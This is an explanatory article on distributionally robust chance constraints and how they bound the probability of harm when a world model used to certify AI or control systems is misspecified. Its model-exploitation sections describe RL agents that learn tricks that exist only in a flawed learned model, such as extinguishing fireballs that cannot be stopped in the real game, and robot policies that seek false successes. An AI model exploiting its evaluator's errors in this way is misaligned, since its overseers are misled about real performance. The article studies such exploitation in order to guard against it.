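# Distributionally robust chance constraints: bounding the probability of harm when the world model may be wrong

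## Why can a bound on the probability of harm fail when the world model is wrong?

A distributionally robust chance constraint permits an action only if the probability of harm stays below a fixed limit under every probability distribution in a chosen set. An ordinary chance constraint relies on a single estimated distribution. The robust version comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, and belongs to a field that treats the distribution behind a decision problem as itself uncertain (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*).

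The rule matters for AI safety because some proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on a computed bound on harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such proposals with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification and produces a certificate, which is ideally a formal proof but may be something weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other road users, the weather and the road layout, and the specification would be a set of driving rules.

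The certificate holds only relative to the world model. If the model leaves out black ice, a valid proof that the car is safe doesn't show that it is safe on an icy road. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. They reply that every safety strategy rests on some assumptions about the world, and a world model at least writes them down. They also want the guarantee to account for the model's uncertainty, and their definition allows a set of world models or a distribution over them, as well as a single model. In the formal version, a world model may return a set of probability distributions for each state and action. Because nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check every one.

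### The constraint and a running example

A chance constraint, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced in 1959, requires the probability of a harmful outcome to be at most a set risk level, ε. Limiting the average outcome is a much weaker requirement, as a small example in Kim and Jang's *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) illustrates. One strategy costs 0 or 2 with equal probability. Another costs 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both cost 1 on average, but the first exceeds a budget of 1.5 half the time and the second a quarter of the time.

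A planner needs a probability distribution to compute the probability of harm. The world model supplies a single estimated distribution, called the nominal distribution. Suppose a controller sets the pressure x in a vessel. Higher pressure produces more output, so the payoff is x. The actual pressure is x + ξ, where ξ is a random fluctuation, and the vessel bursts if x + ξ reaches 10. Under the nominal distribution, ξ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The permitted probability of harm is 1%.

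A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. The controller must therefore keep a safety margin of 2.33, which makes the highest permitted setting x = 7.67. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 rather than the assumed 1, this margin covers only 1.55 standard deviations, and the vessel bursts about 6% of the time. The controller solved its problem correctly but used the wrong distribution. With the true one, the highest setting that meets the 1% limit is 6.51.

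A modest error in the model causes a larger relative violation when the certified risk limit is stricter. If the limit is 0.1%, the same mistake about the standard deviation yields a harm rate of about 2%, twenty times the limit. For a limit of one in a million, the true rate is about 760 times the limit.

### Where the error comes from

Several problems can make a model's standard deviation 1 when the true value is 1.5, and more data fixes only one of them.

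A bound can fail because the risk was estimated from too few samples. A plan that causes harm 3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 100 trials without an accident, and anyone who estimates the risk by counting accidents would then put it at zero. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) reports that sample-based estimates severely understated the true violation probability in its tests. With the number of samples fixed, the violation rate of the resulting solutions stopped falling at a certain level, however large the optimizer's budget was. Kim and Jang calculated the effect of limited samples for a digital-health trial with 349 participants and 17 candidate strategies. At 95% confidence, a nominal limit of 20% guarantees only a limit of about 30%. By their formula, reducing that gap from ten percentage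 points to one would take roughly 32,600 participants.

More data does not correct an error in the model's form. Someone who fits a normal distribution to heavy-tailed data will, with enough data, get the mean and standard deviation right but still get the probability of an extreme event wrong. Suppose ξ does have a standard deviation of 1 but follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. The setting of 7.67 then causes harm 1.4% of the time, which might be tolerable. If the limit had been 0.1%, the same mistake would have made the harm rate six times the limit.

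This problem arises in practice. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains agents under a limit on accumulated cost, notes that the common normal approximation underestimates tail risk. In power-grid planning, forecast errors can be heavy-tailed or skewed, and *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that distributions that fit these errors better led to fewer constraint violations on held-out data.

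The bound can also fail because conditions change between data collection and deployment. The fluctuations in the vessel may have been logged during calm months, with a storm season ahead. Sometimes the decision itself causes the change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely in tests. If human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, the test record no longer supports the inference that the car will be safe. They expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and advise designers to assume that such shifts will occur. For this reason, some optimization models, including the one in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026), let the uncertainty depend on the decision.

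From here on, misspecification means any difference between the nominal distribution and the true one that more data of the same kind would not remove. This includes differences caused by assuming the wrong form for the distribution or by changes in the world, but not those caused by having too few samples.

### Why optimization makes it worse

So far, the controller has encountered the model's error by chance. An optimizer makes this more likely because it compares many plans and keeps the one that scores best, and a plan can score well because the model underestimates its risk.

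Suppose the controller has eleven vessels, all with a true standard deviation of 1.5. The model's estimates of that standard deviation run evenly from 1.0 to 2.0, so they are right on average. Each vessel's permitted setting is 10 minus 2.33 times its estimate. A controller that picked a vessel at random and ran it at its permitted limit would cause harm 1.8% of the time. An optimizer chooses the highest permitted setting, which is 7.67 on the vessel with the lowest estimate, and causes harm 6% of the time. Its selection introduces a bias by favoring the vessel whose standard deviation the model underestimates most.

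Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Kim and Jang describe how it affects constraints: even if the cost estimate for every strategy is unbiased, the strategies that pass a budget test are disproportionately those whose cost was underestimated, so the recommended strategy can actually be over budget. The payoff is also overestimated. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) explains that the best value found on a sample is, on average, better than the best value truly available. As the sample grows, the amount by which the chosen solution falls short of its estimate shrinks, but the chance that it falls short does not vanish. When the model is misspecified, more data of the same kind does not reduce the errors that come from the misspecification, and a wider search mostly increases the number of errors that can influence the optimizer's choice.

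### Model exploitation

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible. Trial and error in the real world is slow and sometimes dangerous, so researchers often train the agent inside a learned world model. Model exploitation occurs when an optimizer chooses plans that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the idea back to older worries about "model bias" in control theory. According to the paper, researchers in 2018 described policies exploiting regions with little data, and model exploitation was a standard term by the end of that decade.

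In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a video game where the player must dodge fireballs. They trained a neural network to predict what happens next, then trained an agent entirely inside that network's predictions. The agent's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early runs, the agent found tricks that don't exist in the real game. It moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from shooting, and when a fireball did begin to form, the agent could put it out by moving a certain way.

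Ha and Schmidhuber could also turn up a "temperature" that made the model's predictions more random. They trained agents at several settings and then ran each one in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agent scored a near-perfect 2,086 in its model but 193 in reality, slightly worse than a policy of random moves, which scored 210. Adding noise to the model's predictions raised the real score, because a trick that depends on one precise flaw in the predictions stops working when they vary randomly. Too much noise lowered the score again. The experiment is small and scores vary a lot from run to run (the standard deviation at a temperature of 1.15 is 556), but the drop between model and reality is much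 larger than that.

World models have since become much larger, but a 2026 survey of the field, *World Models* (2026), still lists model exploitation as a central concern. Much current work trains robot policies in models that generate video. *WoVR* (2026) notes that prediction errors build up as the policy and the model repeatedly act on each other's outputs, and that the policy can exploit these errors. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared imagined outcomes with simulator results for two-armed robot tasks and found that the baseline models overestimated success, especially for policies that mostly fail. They showed completed grasps where the robot had missed. Their average error in the success rate was 12.92 percentage points, compared with 7.08 for the improved model. Such errors are the most dangerous to optimize against because the agent can learn to seek the reward from each false success.

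Training inside a flawed model can still help. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from a robot policy that succeeded on 48.7% of simulated tasks. An existing method that trains in a world model raised that to 56.8%. *HaWMPO*, which cuts the reward for imagined sequences that a second network rates as unreliable, reached 63.7%. On a physical robot, successes rose from 27 to 32 out of 40 trials, but that is too few trials to settle much. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) plans only three steps ahead, replans after every action and subtracts a penalty where the model's value estimates disagree. Across 24 control tasks, it could significantly improve on the policy it started from.

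The harm seems to concentrate in places the data did not reach. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that crosses a maze by passing through walls, because its model never learned that walls are solid there. It also cites a robotaxi that kept driving with a pedestrian trapped underneath, having failed to model that possibility. The robotaxi example fits less well, because it shows that a gap in a model can cause harm, but not that a search led the car to that gap.

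### The 2026 theorem

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines whether exploitation is a defect of today's models or comes with any imperfect model. It defines exploitability by comparing how policies rank in the model and in the real world. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π in the real world and Ĵ(π) its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two available policies π and π′ such that J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π), meaning that the policy that is worse in reality ranks higher in the model.

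The main theorem applies to policy sets that contain an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy with randomized actions and every slight variation of it. On such a set, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof compares the directions in which the policy's value rises fastest under each model. If these directions differ anywhere in the open subset, some small change improves the policy under one model and worsens it under the other, so the models rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If the directions agree throughout the subset, they agree everywhere because the value function is a ratio of polynomials, and the models rank all policies identically. The result also holds for the set of near-optimal policies, so restricting an optimizer to good policies does not rule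 out exploitability.

Two models that rank policies differently must disagree about some pair of policies. The theorem adds only that these disagreements cannot all involve a tie in one of the models, so the models must rank at least one pair in strictly opposite orders. It does not give the size of this reversal or establish whether a given optimizer would find it. A model can be exploitable in this sense and still lead to an excellent policy.

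A second theorem bounds the size of such reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, h is the effective number of steps, and δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event one step ahead. If the models rank two policies in opposite orders, the smaller of the two margins is at most h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ), and this bound is tight. With δ at 1% and ten steps, the bound is 0.83 out of a possible 10. With a hundred steps it is about 50 out of a possible 100, so an error too small to notice in one prediction can reverse a long-range comparison by a wide margin.

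The results assume finitely many states and actions. The paper's examples are pairs of models for an invented three-state world, and it has no experiments with learned models. In the two exploitable pairs, the actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula allowed 8.79 and 8.52, so the guarantee can be very loose for a particular model.

The theorem is also about expected reward, and a chance constraint can fail even when the model ranks expected rewards correctly. In the vessel example, a higher setting has a higher expected reward under both the nominal and true distributions. But the constraint permits different settings under each distribution, and the optimizer chooses a setting at the edge of the permitted range, where that difference matters most.

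## What does requiring the bound for every distribution in a set guarantee?

A distributionally robust chance constraint replaces the nominal distribution with an ambiguity set 𝒫, which holds every distribution that the designer is unwilling to rule out. The constraint permits a decision x only if

sup { P(harm under x) : P ∈ 𝒫 } ≤ ε.

The supremum, sup, is the highest probability of harm that any distribution in the set gives for the decision x. If there is no highest probability, it is the smallest number that none of the probabilities exceeds. The distribution that gives the highest probability is called the worst-case distribution, and it can differ between decisions.

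In the vessel example, suppose the designer is sure that ξ is normal with mean 0 but knows only that its standard deviation lies between 1 and 1.5. At any setting below 10, a larger standard deviation makes a burst more likely. The worst-case distribution therefore has a standard deviation of 1.5, and the highest permitted setting is 6.51.

*Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2022) distinguishes an individual chance constraint, which limits the probability of one kind of failure, from a joint one, which limits the probability that any of several failures occurs. Ten independent vessels that each just meet a 1% limit on the chance of bursting have a 9.6% chance of at least one burst. A joint constraint limits that combined probability directly, but its ambiguity set must then also describe how fluctuations in the ten vessels are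 related.

### From one distribution to all of them

If the set contains only the nominal distribution, the rule is the ordinary chance constraint. At the other extreme, the set contains every distribution on a given range of outcomes, called the support. Kuhn and colleagues show that the problem then becomes classical robust optimization, which plans against the worst single outcome and ignores probabilities. Because the set includes distributions that put all their probability on one value, the worst-case probability of harm is 1 if any value in the range would burst the vessel, and 0 otherwise. Risk levels of 1% and 50% therefore permit the same settings.

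| Ambiguity set for ξ | Highest permitted setting | Harm rate if the true standard deviation is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7.67 | 6% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 to 1.5 | 6.51 | 1% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 to 2 | 5.35 | 0.1% |
| Every distribution between −5 and 5 | just under 5 | 0.04% |
| Every distribution on the real line | none | – |

At one extreme, Charnes and Cooper's chance constraints of the 1950s assumed a known distribution, as did the joint versions that Miller and Wagner and then Prékopa developed. At the other, Allen Soyster proposed robust optimization in 1973. The middle ground, planning against a set of distributions, goes back to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Scarf chose the quantity that maximized expected profit under the least favourable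 demand distribution with that mean and variance. Jitka Dupačová studied similar problems from 1966.

These early models concerned expected profit or cost. Laurent El Ghaoui, Maksim Oks and Francois Oustry applied the idea to quantiles of a loss in 2003. In 2006, Giuseppe Calafiore and El Ghaoui required constraints to hold with high probability under every distribution with known bounds on its moments. That year, Emre Erdoğan and Garud Iyengar studied what they called ambiguous chance constraints, using the set of all distributions within a fixed Prohorov distance of a known one. Two distributions are within a Prohorov distance θ if one can be turned into the other by moving all but a fraction θ of the probability a distance of at most θ. *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (2024) describes the practical method that came out of this work, which draws samples from the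 known distribution and requires the decision to be safe at every point within θ of every sample. For the vessel, the controller would take the largest sampled fluctuation, add θ and stay that far below 10.

The term "distributionally robust optimization" became dominant later, after Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye used it in 2010, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019).

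### The coverage argument

Let P₀ be the true distribution, and suppose that it belongs to 𝒫. This event is called coverage. For any decision x that the constraint permits,

P₀(harm under x) ≤ sup { P(harm under x) : P ∈ 𝒫 } ≤ ε.

The first inequality holds because P₀ is one of the distributions in the set. The second is the constraint itself.

The argument applies to every permitted decision x, however it was found. It covers a plan picked at random, one found by searching a billion plans, and one chosen by an adversary who knows P₀. An optimizer can still exploit errors in the model's payoff estimate and choose a plan that performs badly, but it cannot push the probability of harm above ε. A designer who wants the same protection for the payoff can rank plans by their worst-case payoff over the set. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) proves that, under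 coverage, this worst-case value is a lower bound on the chosen action's true expected payoff.

In the previous section's example of eleven vessels, an optimizer that relied on the estimated standard deviations caused harm 6% of the time. Suppose each vessel instead has an ambiguity set of normal distributions whose standard deviations are within 0.5 of its estimate. Since the estimates run from 1.0 to 2.0, every set includes a distribution with the true standard deviation of 1.5. The optimizer still picks the vessel with the lowest estimate, but the highest setting permitted for that vessel is now 6.51, and the harm rate is 1%.

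Coverage must hold for all the vessels at once, meaning that every vessel's set contains its true distribution. If the sets extend only 0.3 either side of the estimate, nine of the eleven vessels are still safe at their permitted limits, but the optimizer picks one of the other two and runs it at 6.98, which causes harm 2.2% of the time. The same problem arises when the decision changes the distribution, because each decision then needs its own set. The coverage theorem in *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) therefore bounds the probability that every one of these sets contains its true distribution.

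A conventional safety test gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose an engineer fixes a plan and then runs 299 trials without an accident. A plan with a harm rate of 1% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time, so the engineer can reject such a harm rate with 95% confidence. Now suppose a search proposes 1,000 plans, each with a true harm rate of 1.5%, and tests them all this way. Each plan has a 1.1% chance of passing, so about eleven pass, and all of them are unsafe. The test is valid for each plan separately, but the 95% confidence doesn't apply to a plan selected because it passed.

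Statisticians can correct for the number of plans. With 1,000 plans, 986 accident-free trials per plan would restore 95% confidence in all the results together. But this correction requires knowing how many plans the search could have returned. If there are infinitely many, the usual replacement for the count is a measure of how complex the family of plans is, and *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that such measures can be hard to estimate, or even to show finite. The coverage argument needs neither a count nor a complexity measure, because it requires the set to contain the true distribution, which stays the same however many plans the optimizer considers.

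### Two levels of probability

A designer who builds the set from data cannot be certain that it contains the true distribution. Let β be the probability, over the draw of the data, that it does not. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, every permitted decision causes harm with probability at most ε.

The risk level ε concerns fluctuations while the vessel is running, and β concerns the sample from which the designer built the set. If coverage fails, the argument gives no limit on the probability of harm. Even if harm is certain in that case, its overall probability is at most ε + β. With ε at 1% and β at 5%, this bound is 6%. Reducing ε to one in a million only lowers the bound to about 5%, so a very strict risk level gains little overall unless β is similarly small.

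Repeated use does not average out β either. If a controller sets the pressure every day for ten years using a set built from one data set, that set contains the true distribution on all of those days or on none of them. A later section covers how large the set must be for a given β.

### Coverage is sufficient but not necessary

The bound can hold even when the set does not contain the true distribution, as one case in the table above shows. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 exceeds 5 about 0.04% of the time, so it is outside the set of distributions between −5 and 5. The settings that this set permits still meet the 1% limit under that normal distribution. In the vessel example, only the chance of a large upward fluctuation matters, so the bound still holds if the set is badly wrong only about drops in pressure.

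*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the set through the expected loss of each available decision, because a distribution affects the optimization only through those losses. The set contains the distributions under which no decision's expected loss exceeds its estimate from the data by more than a fixed tolerance. Distributions that give decisions lower expected losses than the data suggest can stay in the set, because they never produce the worst case. The designer then has to bound the estimation error for all the decisions together, which can take much less data than estimating the whole distribution.

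The scenario approach, which Kuhn and colleagues review, gives a two-level guarantee without an ambiguity set. The planner samples outcomes and picks the best decision that is safe in all of them. With one decision variable, 299 samples give 95% confidence that the chosen decision has at most a 1% probability of harm. With ten variables, the sample-size formula requires about 1,570 for the same guarantee. The guarantee applies to the decision the optimizer chooses, but the proof requires a convex problem with a unique solution, and the samples must come from the distribution the system will face.

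These results have changed how researchers justify ambiguity sets. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) recounts that early guarantees showed that the set was a confidence region for the unknown distribution and derived everything else from that. Later work bounds the error in the predicted cost directly. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) adds that someone solving a single problem can shape the set around that problem and have high confidence in the result without being equally confident that the set contains the true distribution.

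### The optimality theorem

The best-known result of this second kind is in *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017). The paper considers a planner who uses data to predict the expected cost of each decision, then picks the decision with the lowest prediction. Out-of-sample disappointment is the probability, over the draw of the data, that the true expected cost of the chosen decision exceeds its predicted cost. This probability is high when the prediction is a simple average of the data. Even for a decision fixed in advance, the sample average falls below the true expected cost about half the time, however large the sample.

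A planner can avoid disappointment by predicting absurdly high costs. Van Parys and colleagues therefore ask for the lowest predictions that still keep disappointment under control. They require its probability to shrink at least as fast as e^(−rT) as the number of samples T grows, whatever the true distribution is. Among all the ways of turning data into predictions, they prove that one is best: take the worst-case expected cost over all distributions P for which

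Σ P̂(i) log( P̂(i) / P(i) ) ≤ r,

where P̂(i) is the fraction of the sample in which outcome i occurred. The sum is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how surprising the observed frequencies would be if P were true. So a distributionally robust method emerges as the optimum even though the planner was free to use any other.

The proof uses the fact that if P is the true distribution, the chance of seeing frequencies close to P̂ shrinks roughly like e^(−DT), where D is the relative entropy between P̂ and P. Suppose a rival method predicts a lower cost than the robust one for some data set. Then some distribution with D slightly below r gives a true cost above the rival's prediction. If that distribution is the true one, such data appear often enough that the rival's disappointment shrinks too slowly.

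The order of the two distributions in the formula matters for safety. Suppose none of the recorded fluctuations would have burst the vessel at a given setting. The formula still allows a harm probability of up to 1 − e^(−r), which is about 1% when r is 0.01. Much of the earlier literature reversed the order of P̂ and P. That version allows only distributions confined to outcomes already in the data, so its worst-case probability of harm would be zero.

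The theorem assumes finitely many possible outcomes, independent samples from one fixed distribution, a cost that varies continuously with the decision, and predictions that vary continuously with the observed frequencies. Treating harm as a yes-or-no event violates the continuity condition on costs, but *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* later removed that condition for the finite case, so the result extends to predicted probabilities of harm. The optimality is also only asymptotic. With T samples and d possible outcomes, the bound on disappointment is (T + 1)^d e^(−rT). For ten outcomes and r = 0.05, this bound is above 1 at 1,000 samples, so it is uninformative, and it falls below 5% only at about 1,530 samples.

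"Optimal" here means that the method's cost estimates are the least pessimistic ones that meet the requirement. Its decisions may not have the lowest cost in practice.

Van Parys and colleagues stress that their set is not meant as a confidence region, since r is the required rate of decay. With finitely many outcomes this distinction is smaller than it sounds, because their proof also uses the coverage argument, bounding disappointment by the probability that the true distribution lies outside the set. That argument fails when the true distribution is continuous, because the set never contains it. Every distribution in the set must give positive probability to each exact value in the data, which no continuous distribution does.

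Giving up coverage in this way can also remove the protection against search. Suppose ξ is uniform between −1 and 1, a decision is a whole number n, and its cost is sin(nξ). Every n has a true expected cost of 0, but for almost any finite sample, some n makes sin(nξ) close to −1 at every recorded value. The worst-case distribution can shift at most 1 − e^(−r) of the probability to other values, where the cost is at most 1, so the predicted worst-case expected cost for that n is at most about 1 − 2e^(−r), which is negative whenever r is below 0.69. For any n fixed in advance, the prediction is very likely to be a valid upper bound once the sample is large, but with such an r, an optimizer that looks for the lowest prediction finds an n whose prediction is below its true expected cost.

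*Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves a version of this for a continuous range of decisions, where the optimizer's choice disappoints with probability 1. The paper also shows that the bound again holds for all decisions at once if the set allows the recorded values to move a small distance before the relative entropy is computed. A designer who relies on a set that does not contain the true distribution therefore needs to know whether its guarantee applies to the selected plan or only to each plan separately.

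Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn (2021), in *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization*, treat a data-driven decision as a function from data to actions, and the ambiguity set as a way to construct a good function. Their optimality theorem covers some dependent data, such as records from a Markov chain, where each state depends on the one before. The theorem assumes that the true distribution belongs to a known parametric family, and that some summary of the data keeps all the relevant information and has large errors that become exponentially rare as the data grow.

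These optimality results all assume that the data come from the process the decision will face and that any assumed family contains the true distribution, so they do not address misspecification. The coverage argument does not depend on where the set came from, so an engineer whose log covers only calm months can widen the set to include storm conditions. The bound will then hold in a storm if the widened set contains the storm distribution, which the engineer cannot check from the log.

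## How much margin do sets based on means, covariances or likelihood ratios demand?

The coverage argument works for any ambiguity set that contains the true distribution, but these sets can require very different safety margins. In the vessel example, a controller that knew the true standard deviation of 1.5 would keep a margin of 3.49 and run at 6.51. Any margin beyond that is conservatism, a loss of performance that safety under the true distribution doesn't require. This section compares moment sets, which contain all distributions with given or bounded means and covariances, with divergence sets, which limit how far likelihoods may differ from the nominal ones.

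### Knowing only the mean and variance

Suppose the designer knows that ξ has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, but knows nothing about its shape. If ξ is at least t, then (ξ + u)² is at least (t + u)² for any u ≥ 0. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a multiple of its average, so

P(ξ ≥ t) ≤ E[(ξ + u)²] / (t + u)² = (σ² + u²) / (t + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/t. Substituting that value gives the one-sided Chebyshev bound, also known as Cantelli's inequality:

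P(ξ ≥ t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).

Cantelli's bound equals ε when the margin t is σ√((1−ε)/ε). At a risk level of 1%, a designer who knows only the mean and variance therefore needs a margin of 9.95σ, while one who assumes a normal distribution would use 2.33σ. The gap widens as the limit gets stricter, because the normal quantile grows very slowly while the Cantelli factor, √((1−ε)/ε), roughly triples with each tenfold reduction in ε. At a risk level of one in a million, the normal quantile is 4.75 and the Cantelli factor is 1,000.

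With a standard deviation of 1.5, the required margin is 14.9. The vessel bursts at 10, so the highest permitted setting would be −4.9. If pressure cannot be negative, the controller cannot run the vessel.

The bound cannot be tightened without more information, because one distribution in the set reaches it. That distribution gives ξ the value 14.9 with probability 1% and −0.15 otherwise, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.5. It places all the harmful probability at the point where the vessel bursts, because moving it further out would use more of the fixed variance without making a burst more likely.

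The same calculation covers decisions with many uncertain quantities, provided that safety is a linear condition such as a(x)ᵀξ ≤ b(x). If the vector ξ has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then a(x)ᵀξ is a single number with mean a(x)ᵀμ and variance a(x)ᵀΣa(x). The robust constraint is therefore

a(x)ᵀμ + √((1−ε)/ε) · √(a(x)ᵀΣa(x)) ≤ b(x).

Küçükyavuz and Jiang trace this exact form to El Ghaoui and colleagues (2003). They also link it to conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst ε fraction of cases. A limit on CVaR is normally stricter than a chance constraint because it takes into account how large the losses are in those cases. Over a set with a fixed mean and covariance, however, the two worst-case constraints are equivalent. The two-point distribution shows why. Its worst 1% of cases all have the same loss, so their average equals the smallest loss among them.

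In practice, the designer has to estimate the moments. Kuhn and colleagues describe a set by Delage and Ye that lets the mean lie anywhere in an ellipsoid around its estimate and bounds the average squared deviation from that estimate. If this bound is 2.25 (1.5²) for the vessel, uncertainty about the mean adds almost nothing to the margin, because the margin is at most √(2.25/0.01) = 15 by Markov's inequality, however far the mean is from 0.

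### Adding a single peak

A distribution with 1% of its probability at one remote point looks implausible for a pressure fluctuation. Designers often rule it out by assuming that the density has a single peak and falls away on both sides. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Arbitrarily Disturbed LTI Systems* (2023) uses the resulting bound, the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality:

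P(ξ ≥ λσ) ≤ 4 / (9(λ² + 1)) for λ > √(5/3).

Setting this equal to ε gives a multiplier of √(4/(9ε) − 1). *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (2015) lists this factor beside the others, including a smaller one for distributions that are also symmetric. They give these multiples of the standard deviation:

| Assumption about ξ | ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
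|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.64 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Single peak and symmetric | 2.11 | 4.71 | 14.9 |
| Single peak | 2.81 | 6.59 | 21.1 |
| Mean and standard deviation only | 4.36 | 9.95 | 31.6 |

Requiring the distribution to have a single peak lowers the vessel's margin from 14.9 to 9.9, which is just low enough to permit a setting of 0.1. The worst-case distribution puts 97% of its probability at −0.23 and spreads the other 3% evenly from there up to 14.9. Only a third of that 3% lies beyond the margin. The rest must fill the gap between the peak and the harmful region, because leaving it empty would create a second peak.

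Even a weak unimodality assumption helps. *The Value of Including Unimodality Information in Distributionally Robust Optimal Power Flow* (2018) uses a parameter α that equals 1 when each quantity's distribution has a single peak; larger values allow more general shapes. In a related power-grid example that Küçükyavuz and Jiang review, the difference from the plain moment set disappeared only when α exceeded about 10,000.

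The 2015 grid study tested these factors on 2,207 historical forecast errors, with a permitted violation rate of 10%. The constraints that limited the plan were violated on average 7% of the time under the symmetric single-peak assumption, 3% under the single-peak assumption and 0.25% when the planner used only the mean and covariance. The planner had estimated the mean and covariance from the same data, so the study did not test the plan on new conditions. The study also ran a statistical test for multiple peaks and reported the high p-values as strong support for a single peak. But a high p-value means only that the test did not detect a second peak, and a rare fault might contribute too few readings to form a visible one.

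The single-peak assumption leaves out some of the faults that a safety designer worries about. If a valve occasionally sticks and adds 12 units of pressure, for example, the distribution has a second peak inside the harmful region. The grid study suggests using only the mean and covariance where electricity trading can cause sudden jumps in supply.

### Why more data doesn't remove the gap

As the sample grows, the estimated mean and variance approach the true ones, but a moment set still contains every distribution that shares them. Even with unlimited data on the vessel under its true conditions, the set would require a margin of 14.9 where 3.49 is enough. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, point out that constraints based on moment sets therefore never come close to the ordinary chance constraint, however much data the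 designer collects.

Higher moments recover some of the lost information. The true distribution has a fourth moment, E[ξ⁴], of 15.2, so Markov's inequality applied to ξ⁴ gives a sufficient margin of (15.2/0.01)^(1/4), or 6.2. Kuhn and colleagues warn that optimization with higher moments is computationally hard in general. They also describe a set that limits the average of e^(sξ) for every s. With suitable limits, this set contains only distributions whose tails are no heavier than a normal's, and a margin of 4.6 would be enough for the vessel. But both refinements assume something about extreme events that we cannot confirm from a log of ordinary ones. Either would exclude the Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom from the first section, because its fourth moment is infinite.

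The large margin does make the constraint more tolerant of errors in the standard deviation. Suppose the designer builds the moment set with the model's standard deviation of 1, which gives a margin of 9.95. If the true value is 1.5, the harm rate is at most 2.2%, whatever the shape of the distribution. For any risk limit, this error raises the worst-case harm rate to at most 2.25 times the limit, where 2.25 is the ratio of the true variance to the model's. Under the normal assumption, the same error made the harm rate 760 times a limit of one in a million.

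### Kullback–Leibler balls

A divergence set keeps the shape of the nominal distribution as a starting point. The most common choice contains every distribution P with

D(P‖P₀) = ∫ p(z) log( p(z) / p₀(z) ) dz ≤ θ,

where P₀ is now the nominal distribution, p and p₀ are the two densities and θ is the radius. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order from the optimality theorem in the previous section.

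Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved that the robust constraint is equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint under the nominal distribution, with a stricter risk level ε′. Let q be the nominal probability of harm for some decision. The way to raise it to p with the least divergence is to multiply every likelihood inside the harmful region by p/q and every likelihood outside it by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Only two outcomes then matter, harm and no harm. The decision is permitted exactly when q ≤ ε′, where ε′ is the value below ε that solves

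ε log(ε/ε′) + (1 − ε) log( (1 − ε)/(1 − ε′) ) = θ.

Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, reached the same equation by a different route and extended the method to other divergences. When ε is small and ε′ is much smaller still, the second term is close to −ε, which gives

ε′ ≈ ε · exp(−θ/ε − 1).

The radius is divided by the risk limit ε inside an exponential, so when ε is small, even a small radius tightens the limit substantially. Hu and Hong calculated that a 5% limit becomes 2.5% at a radius of 0.01, 0.27% at 0.1 and about 4 in 100 billion at 1.

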